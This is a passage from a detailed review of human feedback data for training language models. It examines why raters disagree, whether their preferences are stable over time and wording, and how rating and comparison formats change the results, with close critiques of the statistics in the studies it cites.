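| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
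| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them makes a plain mistake. In one example, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The original crowdworker chose an answer that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Raters can also disagree because the request is subjective, as when a user asks what to do on a trip and one answer proposes shopping while the other proposes a zoo. They may also use different criteria. For example, one rater may like a direct answer while another prefers a clarifying question. Finally, raters may have different thresholds, so that they see the same flaw but only one of them considers it serious.

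The 64% applies only to items in the group that makes up 7% of the data, and only to those whose original label was also rejected by a majority of the new raters, so it is not an error rate for the whole dataset. Even if it held for the entire group, such mistakes would make up less than 5% of the dataset, though the remaining labels surely contain others.

When the three new raters disagreed with one another, the cause was a plain mistake in only 2% of cases and a subjective request, criterion or threshold in 94%. This is better evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion than their own coding, because these raters gave their reasons. Having to write a reason probably made them more careful than most paid raters, so ordinary work may contain many more mistakes. The two studies are compatible, since a single label from a hurried crowdworker can be wrong even if careful raters disagree mostly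 because they want different things.

Yeh and colleagues call their eight reward models "gold", which overstates their reliability. Such models learn from preference data, including UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, so they can all share a bias. Their unanimity is also weaker evidence if reward models favour one answer as strongly when human raters are divided as when they agree. The models could not reject both answers, which is a serious limitation for the harmlessness data. All eight agreed with the human label on only 22% of that data, compared with 42% of the helpfulness data. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not match what people prefer. But the new raters agreed with the original label more often when more of the models did, so the models are a reasonable way to find labels worth checking, though they should not be used to decide which answer is right.

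### Preferring one answer and accepting both

A comparison doesn't record how good a rater thinks either answer is. Suppose two raters score answers from 0 to 10 and consider anything above 5 acceptable. The first gives A an 8 and B a 7, and the second gives A a 7 and B an 8. They disagree about which answer is better but agree that both are acceptable. Two raters may also both pick A even though one likes it and the other thinks both answers are terrible.

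When raters disagree about which of two answers is better, many of the disagreements are probably mild. In the test data used by Zhang and colleagues, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other in 42% of the divided pairs from MultiPref and 47% of those from HelpSteer2. In the rest, at least one side had only a slight preference.

In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty people in Malaysia judged answers to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, written by different models, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not, with a short reason. They accepted more than one of a prompt's three answers 70% of the time.

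For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Chua and colleagues use the term "hidden consensus" for the answers that a single-winner rule would discard. For a prompt about a village proverb, all three participants accepted practical advice about local culture, and two also accepted an answer based on reading the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. If training rewards only the most accepted answer, the second answer counts as a failure.

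The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, any given answer would have had a 72% chance of being accepted by at least two of the three people, and 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers. On 21% of prompts, all three people accepted the same two or more answers, compared with 18% expected by chance. So the figures do not show that participants recognised the same set of valid answers, only that people often accept several answers when they are free to. The written reasons suggest that at least some of those choices were considered.

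Chua and colleagues argue that forcing raters to choose can create the appearance of a single best answer, which training then assumes exists. A rater who would accept either answer but cannot say so must pick one, and the dataset records that choice as a preference. This mechanism does not depend on their sample, which is too small to establish how common the problem is, even within Malaysia.

### Differences between groups and within them

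People from different backgrounds may have different reasons to find an answer harmful. To study this, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 judgements of every conversation, an unusually large number.

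Raters went through a list of possible harms, and the researchers counted a conversation as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of them. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Raters in some ethnic groups agreed with one another more than raters in others did, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, while White raters agreed most by the share of raters who gave the most popular verdict.

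Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic traits influenced safety judgements more than others, but they acknowledge that they could not fully distinguish sincere beliefs from careless work. For example, one reason they removed raters was for giving every conversation the same label. A bored rater might do this, but so might someone who sincerely thinks that nothing a chatbot writes is dangerous.

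Two groups of raters can differ clearly on average even when most of the disagreement is within each group. Suppose two groups of equal size choose between answers A and B.

| Share preferring A in each group | Two people from the same group disagree | Two people from different groups disagree | Share of the variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 48% | 52% | 4% |
| 80% and 20% | 32% | 68% | 36% |

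In the first row, knowing a person's group barely helps to predict their choice, even though the groups differ by 20 points. Even with the much larger gap in the second row, almost two thirds of the variance is within the groups. Real political divisions can fall between these two cases. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 73% of Malay respondents supported keeping privileges for Bumiputera, an official category that includes Malays, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. If everyone else in each group took the opposite side, two Malay respondents would disagree 39% of the time, and a Malay and an East Malaysian respondent would disagree 57% of the time.

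DICES has enough judgements for this kind of calculation, but Aroyo and colleagues do not report how much of the variance lies between groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works on the subject, treats demographic labels as a way to define and check a population, and warns against assuming that a group has one characteristic view. Ignoring groups is also risky. In one of the survey's examples, 80% of one group and 20% of another prefer an option, while a model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. The model's overall average of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 points.

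*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of differences within countries. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday chatbot requests and chose among four answers to each. Three of the answers were picked to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, such as secular versus traditional, or self-expression versus economic and physical security. The fourth was a model's ordinary answer.

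In all five countries, most people's average scores were near the middle, with substantial numbers towards every extreme. Zhang, Milli and colleagues interpret this as wide variation in values within each country. They are probably right, but part of the spread must be chance. The two value scales together covered 70% of the requests, so each participant made only about seven choices on each scale. If everyone had picked at random among the three prepared answers, a quarter of participants would have scored below 0.3 or above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find out how much of the variation is stable, researchers could check whether a person's choices on half the requests predict their choices on the other half.

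The same study identified a reason ordinary datasets may understate disagreement. Developers usually get the answers for comparison by sampling repeatedly from a model, and these answers tend to express similar values. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers contained one with traditional values, and 30% contained one that stressed security. When a user writes about struggling with a loss, for example, some people would want an answer that draws on their faith and others would not. Raters' choices can't reveal this difference if all four answers are secular.

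Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. The team used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single request. But answers picked to differ in their values will divide people more often than the ones users normally see, so a rate of disagreement always depends partly on which answers the raters were shown.

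### Experts who disagree on principle

Hiring experts does not remove these differences. In DICES, a safety specialist labelled each conversation, and five colleagues checked the label. This expert label differed from the ordinary raters' majority view in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the experts judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Careless clicking would not produce such a lopsided result. These specialists also write the rules that raters follow, so their labels are a good standard for extension, in Coyne's sense, but not for evidence about what the public finds harmful.

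The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* disagreed even after a 90-minute session in which they practised with the rubric and discussed their differences. They disagreed most about answers to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts. On a five-point scale, their ratings of these answers differed from the mean of the three by about 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

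Interviews after the ratings revealed three approaches. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient if it could not. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat and not try again. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot see. Expert B remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response", meaning that no further examination would show which of them was right.

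Their sharpest disagreement was over whether answers made the limits of an AI system clear. Expert C gave high marks only if the answer included an explicit reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that Expert A gave a 4. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.20, which means agreement was worse than chance.

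This is a difference of principle, but it might distort comparisons less than ratings. Expert C gave almost every answer the same low mark, so on this factor C would usually have called two answers equal. Averaging the ratings can also produce a mark that neither expert would defend, such as a 3 from a 4 and a 2.

Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, cannot represent the profession, and people interviewed about their ratings may make them sound more reasoned than they were. Each expert also rated each answer only once, so the researchers could not measure how much of the disagreement came from experts rating inconsistently. Still, the 96% match between A's 4s and C's 2s is hard to explain unless each was consistently applying a different standard.

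### Rival camps or one weak ordering

Raters may disagree often because they apply a roughly shared ranking of the answers erratically, or because they belong to camps with opposed tastes. Majority voting works well in the first case but ignores the preferences of outvoted raters in the second. If each rater ranks at least three answers, a test from voting theory can help to distinguish the two cases.

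Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each rater is consistent. No set of scores can reproduce it, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

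Raters who share even a weak ranking should produce fewer cycles than people ranking at random, while several camps whose rankings rotate, as in the example, should produce more. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to graphic design, not to written answers. Two panels of five professional designers ranked sets of four AI-generated designs, such as posters and flyers, on nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. Five people ranking four items at random would produce a cycle on 21% of prompts.

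The designers produced cycles on between 6% and 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. The rate was below chance for all nine criteria, and significantly so for four. Agreement between pairs of designers was low but positive. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones, ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the image contained the text the prompt asked for. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak ordering with a lot of individual noise, and that the results rule out factions.

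The second part of that conclusion goes too far. If the number of raters is odd and they split into two groups, each with a single shared ranking, there can be no cycles because the larger group wins every comparison. Suppose four designers give one ranking and the fifth always gives the reverse. There are no cycles, yet the average tau is only 0.20, since six of the ten pairs of designers agree perfectly and four disagree perfectly. This is well within the range that Zhu and colleagues observed, and they did find that one designer on each panel was usually part of the most discordant pair. The real rankings were much noisier than in this example, so a weak shared ordering is still a good description of most of the panel, but the cycle rate doesn't show whether a dissenting designer has stable preferences or is careless.

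For written answers, the main collections lack the data for this test. A cycle requires three answers to the same prompt, and MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have only two. Community Alignment has four, but its raters pick a favourite without ranking the others.

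## When the same person gives a different answer

The simplest way to find out whether a judgement reflects a stable preference is to ask the same person again. Most feedback datasets contain no such repeat judgements. Survey researchers and psychologists have collected them for decades, and their results give reason to doubt that every answer reflects a preference.

### Answers without opinions, and opinions formed on the spot

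In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to have answered more or less at random. Such answers are known as non-attitudes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and explains that people give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey greatly changes the pattern of answers.

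The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in 1995. People often have no complete ranking of the options, so they build a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant. Even if those considerations are real, others may come to mind next time. Asking for a numerical rating instead of a choice can even reverse which option they prefer.

Wording influences which considerations come to mind. People choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, and the classic source for this finding is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 work on framing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which mean the same thing but lead to different choices.

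A developer can learn something about what people value from a constructed preference, but nothing from a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are more concerned about ambiguous questions and questions of value, where a rater may have no view or may be responding to the wording.

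### Similar prompts with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms because in both datasets the same person sometimes rated similar items. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They looked for prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, but lowered the threshold to 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called one person's ratings of two similar prompts inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, about one standard deviation of the changes within a rater's scores.

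By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures include many reasonable differences.

The PRISM team looked for inconsistent ratings by matching prompts, but participants were rating answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, a person gave different scores to different answers, as participants were asked to do.

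The same problem probably explains the more alarming finding that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. An appendix covers a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs at the same 0.9 threshold, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. PRISM participants saw up to four models' answers to each opening prompt. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs of these competing answers, which probably make up most of the wider pool.

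The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four, they judged one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks for the personal details a school keeps on its pupils, and the other asks how the school records grades. In 106 cases, a rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Under the appendix's definition, these cases count as consistent. (The main text defines this category differently, but only the appendix's definition fits the average scores.) However, the same 106 cases are also included in the 240 pairs of ratings counted as inconsistent. If they are no longer counted as inconsistent, the rate falls from 35.7% to about 20%.

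### Forty-four exact repeats

In a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which one person had given different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They found 44 such cases, with score gaps of 15 to 90 points and an average gap of 35. One participant wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

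The team sorted each case into one of four categories after considering the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the case.

| Category | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | The greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
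| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a user's statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

These cases cannot show how common instability is, because the team selected only those with gaps of at least 15 points. Kirk and colleagues had already examined cases where one participant rated identical answers, whatever the gap. By coincidence they also found 44, with a median gap of 1 point and an average of 5.8. But in most of them, two related models had given the same answer to one prompt, so the participant saw the duplicates together and could easily score them alike.

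Some of the repeats in the later study may also have appeared side by side. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model, which could be identical. One published example is a reply to a user's thanks for investment advice, scored 100 and 50. The same exchange is unlikely to have come up in two separate conversations. If both scores came from one screen, the participant did not change their mind over time and may have ignored the duplicate. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the slider, which an ignored answer would get if the slider started there. Even repeats from separate conversations were probably close together in time, since the whole task took 70 minutes on average.

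The categories are also inferences, because nobody asked the participants why their scores differed. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or writing tasks. They see this as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but they had used the content to assign the categories. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

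Rating a greeting is also a strange test of whether people have opinions, because someone can be quite sure that "How can I help you today?" is a good reply without knowing how far along a slider to put it. Converse's respondents, by contrast, may have had no view at all.

### The effect of wording

The three reworded pairs in PluriHarms are better evidence because about 90 to 100 people rated each pair, and the results include people who answered consistently.

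| What both prompts asked about | Average harm scores for the two wordings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Over the three pairs, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points and another 12.5% by 16 to 30.

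Large changes were about equally common for the app and reactor prompts, but they affected the averages differently. The changes for the app prompt went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so an average over many raters would hardly depend on the wording. The average for the reactor prompt moved by 15 points, which is bias rather than random error if the two wordings really are equivalent.

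However, the paired prompts may not be equivalent. In one pair, the first prompt asks how to increase a reactor's reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the second asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this a 100-point change for the same dangerous request, but a rater who knows little about reactors could take the first for sabotage and the second for an engineering question. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the team acknowledges that someone else should check those decisions.

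The comparison also lacks a control. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so we can't tell how many of the 24% would have changed their score by more than 30 points even if the wording had stayed the same.

In the four pairs where one prompt was meant to be more harmful, 7.9% of the ratings scored the other prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version. A misread prompt or a slip of the slider could explain those scores more easily than the rater's values could. The team also surveyed 15 people using two reworded prompts. Two of them (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points, which is too few people to add much evidence.

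### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

In the study's best-known result, removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If that is right, instability affects what a model learns to refuse. But this analysis defines inconsistency differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from all those the person rated. A ratio near 1 means that scores vary as much within a theme as they do across random prompts. A low ratio means that scores within the theme are more alike, which the team interprets as a sign of stable preferences. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average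 than those of the less consistent half.

To see whether this affects verdicts, the team repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all the raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen is 11.3% of 150 prompts, and the two counts together are 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them, or the analysis may have covered fewer prompts. The filter removes half of the raters rather than just a few unreliable ones. Most of the prompts are also borderline by design, so even a small shift in the average can change the verdict.

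A more serious problem is that the ratio can make strict raters look consistent. Suppose two raters can tell exactly how severe each prompt is, and each always applies the same cut-off. The strict rater gives 100 to everything with a severity above 30 and 0 to the rest. The lenient rater does the same with a cut-off of 70. Five prompts about child harm have severities of 40, 50, 60, 80 and 90. The strict rater gives all five 100, so the variance and the ratio are both zero. The lenient rater gives three of them 0 and two of them 100. If 30% of all the prompts have a severity above 70, the lenient rater's ratio is 1.4, which counts as worse than random.

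Dividing by each rater's own variance is meant to correct for differences in how people use the scale. It helps when someone gives nearly every prompt in the dataset the same score, since both variances are then small, but not when someone's scores reach the top of the scale only on the harmful themes. Strictness could therefore explain some or all of the 13-point difference. A fairer test would identify inconsistent raters by having raters score the same prompts again.

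### The replies to objections

One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that a better statistical model of noise, with separate settings for each rater and item, could account for the inconsistency. They reply that the causes need different treatment, because a developer should discard a non-attitude but may want to keep a constructed preference. This is right in principle, but a developer cannot tell the two apart from the scores alone. They also reply that noise models cope badly with inconsistency that leans towards leniency, but this reply relies on the doubtful ratio.

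Another objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. The team replies that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and that they persist among people who pass attention checks and judge clear-cut items consistently. General carelessness is therefore a poor explanation. Occasional lapses could still explain some of the inconsistencies, since a person who passes every check can still skim an item.

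They argue that systematic errors do not average out. They also argue that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on human feedback, even though some people expect automatic rewards to replace it. They think checking is affordable, and estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering out inconsistent judgements would produce a better reward model.

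### Repeated choices about kidney patients

The best measurements of instability come from research on moral judgements rather than ratings of model responses. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The two studies had 30 and 82 participants, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 pairs of patients in each session were repeated in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

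For each repeated pair, the researchers measured how often a person departed from their own more frequent choice. In the second study, this happened at most 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% on controversial ones. Across both studies, the range for controversial pairs was about 10% to 18%. Misclicks probably explain little of this, because the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they changed it less than 2% of the time.

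These percentages understate how often people change their answers. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The departure rate also can't exceed 50%, because a departure is by definition the less frequent choice.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who passed every attention check and completed at least three of the five sessions. Each patient's profile listed eight features, such as dependent children, years of life to be gained and past violent crimes. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, ranging from an easy choice, where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, to a hard one, where the features split four against four.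 On average, participants changed their response 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on the harder ones.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern if it describes a single person's choices. A 1% rate of departures corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the two scores, and a 14% rate to a gap of 1.8. The person still prefers one patient in the second case, but less strongly. Instability on hard cases therefore doesn't prove that people lack preferences, and most of these participants were far from choosing at random.

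Keswani and colleagues are more interested in why people change their answers. Someone may change their view of what makes an allocation fair after thinking about it further. The researchers call this a legitimate change, and a model trained on the person's choices should follow it. Someone may also answer differently because they are tired or distracted, and the model should ignore that. The researchers ask whether a model should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither, and argue that the answer depends on what caused the change.

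How often people depart from their usual answer does not show whether they have reconsidered or their answers are just noisy. Suppose one participant answers A, A, A, A, B, B over six occasions, and another answers A, B, A, A, B, A. Both choose B a third of the time, but the first seems to have changed their mind, while the second seems to waver. Two answers from each participant would not be enough to tell these cases apart.

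The researchers looked for lasting change by fitting a separate statistical model to each participant's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. Random slips would reduce agreement by the same amount whatever the gap, so some people must have been gradually changing how they decided. Some participants came to rely on fewer features. They might have worked out what mattered to them or got bored and taken a shortcut, and their choices alone don't show which. Models trained on the choices of the least stable participants had error rates 5% to 16% higher than models trained on the choices of stable participants.

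These findings concern kidney allocation, and the participants compared short lists of facts about imaginary patients. Raters of chatbot answers instead read whole passages and often have to check claims or guess what a user wanted. The 404 people in the main analysis had also returned repeatedly and passed every check, so they were probably more careful than most raters.

People seem steadier on some other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then scored some of the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order. No score changed by more than one point, though one point is a quarter of the scale, so some of these changes might have counted as inconsistent under a 15-point threshold. Raters agreed much less with each other, and alpha for overall similarity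 was 0.37. People's general principles may also be stable, since 92% of PRISM participants who returned for a later study still endorsed the preferences they had stated earlier.

### Distress and reasoning ability

A rater's circumstances could also change their judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged stress or distress makes raters reward different answers. The distress might come from the conversations they are ranking or from other work, such as labelling harmful content for the same contractor.

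If many raters work under the same conditions, their judgements could shift in the same direction. Suppose rested raters are evenly split between a comforting answer and a practical one, while distressed raters choose the comforting one 70% of the time. If 40% of the judgements come from distressed raters, raters will choose the comforting answer in 58% of comparisons overall, and the reward model will learn this bias towards comfort.

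Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain among these workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is much less on people who rank answers. Public datasets rarely record how long someone had been working or what they had just read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing the answers of public models for signs such as early and intense emotional validation, but a model could pick up that style in many other ways. A more direct test would have the same raters judge the same answers before and after a stretch of distressing work.

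Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared people's consistency with their reasoning ability. Ten people with university degrees took a 20-question test of rational thinking, then twice judged whether GPT-4's answers to similar multiple-choice questions were correct. Those who did well on the test gave the same verdict both times on 92% of answers, compared with 45% for those who did badly.

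The researchers recommend screening raters in this way, but the study is far too small to support that, and it does not report how many of the ten raters were in each group. The lower figure is also odd, because someone who tossed a coin for each yes-or-no verdict would repeat themselves half the time, and people who agreed with the answer key 66% of the time, as this group did, should repeat themselves about 55% of the time if their errors were independent. Legal training may also have played a part, since the discussion of results calls the better group "legal experts", although the method describes groups formed by test score.

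Even a larger study of this kind would mainly show that people who are good at reasoning questions are also good at marking them. Those questions have right answers, and someone who marks them reliably may still waver over which of two condolence letters is better. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in their measure of inconsistency. This evidence is weak because the measure is flawed, but it gives developers no reason to expect a simple screening test to identify consistent raters.

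## Ratings, comparisons and scales

Asking a rater the same question twice tests whether a judgement stays the same over time, while asking it in a different format tests whether the judgement depends on how the rater has to express it. A rater with a settled view of two answers should put them in the same order whether scoring each one or picking the better one. Researchers often assume this consistency when they subtract one answer's score from the other's and treat the difference as a preference.

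### What each format keeps and loses

A rating records how good an answer seems, but people use scales differently. Suppose a lenient rater would give answer A 4 out of 5 and answer B 5, while a strict rater would give them 2 and 3. If only the lenient rater scores A and only the strict rater scores B, A gets the higher score, 4 to 3, even though both raters prefer B.

Specialists also differ in how they use a rating scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts in traditional Chinese painting score paintings from 1 to 5, after showing them reference paintings for the levels of the scale. The experts' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Scores of 1 or 5 made up 10% of one expert's ratings and 81% of another's. Groups of five judged different kinds of painting, which may explain some of the spread.

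Comparisons remove the effect of a rater's strictness, but they don't show how good each item is or, unless the rater also records it, how strongly the rater prefers one. Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. The painting experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 26%.

| Format | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | How good each answer seems | Differences smaller than one step; a common scale across raters |
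| Forced comparison | The order | Level, strength, and whether the rater saw any difference |
| Comparison with ties | The order, and which pairs seem equal | Level and strength |
| Comparison with strength | The order and the size of the gap | Level |
| Marked passages | Which parts are good or bad, and often why | An overall verdict, unless the rater also gives one |

Instructions probably have a large effect on how often raters declare a tie. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters could freely mark two answers as equally good, and did so in 39 of 96 comparisons. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), raters compared tutoring dialogues and were told to choose "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary. The first five raters listed chose it 5 times in 600 judgements. The two studies also used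 different material, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

The standard Bradley-Terry loss needs a winner, so developers often discard ties. An extension that Roger Davidson published in 1970 gives them a probability of their own:

P(tie) = ν × exp((rA + rB)/2) / [exp(rA) + exp(rB) + ν × exp((rA + rB)/2)]

The parameter ν measures how readily raters call a tie. When ν is 1, two answers with equal scores tie 33% of the time, and answers three points apart tie 18% of the time. A tie is therefore evidence that the scores are close, and this evidence is lost when raters must pick a winner.

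### Preference reversals

The classic demonstration that the format can reverse a preference comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered students pairs of bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

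The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

The students chose the safe bet about half the time. When they did, they later put a higher price on the long shot in 83% of cases. When they chose the long shot, they made the opposite reversal, pricing the safe bet higher, in only 6% of cases. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether random error could explain this. Their model came closest to the data when students were equally likely to favour either bet, but it then predicted equal numbers of both kinds of reversal. Indifference is also a poor explanation, since students felt as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about the others.

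In a third experiment, 14 students played for real winnings. They went through the choices and prices three times and heard their earlier answers before the last round. When they chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. An interviewer tried to talk 11 students out of their reversals. Six gave in quickly, three gave in only after seeing how someone could use the inconsistency to keep taking points from them, and two refused.

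Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, but not far enough for a long shot. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. One student explained that the long shot's value had changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something". Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same preference reversals among casino patrons (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

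These experiments compared choices with prices, not with ratings such as a score out of seven. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the probabilities. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) likewise found that people ranked gambles differently when rating them than when pricing them. Changing the mix of gambles altered how people used the scale but had little effect on the rankings. The gambling research therefore shows that a format can systematically shift attention from one feature to another, but it doesn't establish whether rating and comparing chatbot answers differ in this way.

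### A 58% conflict, mostly involving ties

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons agree, using answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Crowdworkers scored 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and others compared the same answers in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers pooled three people's judgements in each format and converted the scores into preferences. They report that the two formats conflicted on 58% of pairs when humans judged and 59.4% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did, but their tables show these two figures reversed.

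The human results, as percentages of all pairs, were:

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: first better | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: second better | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two formats produced the same result on 40.6% of pairs. On another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners on only 14.2% of pairs, far below 58%.

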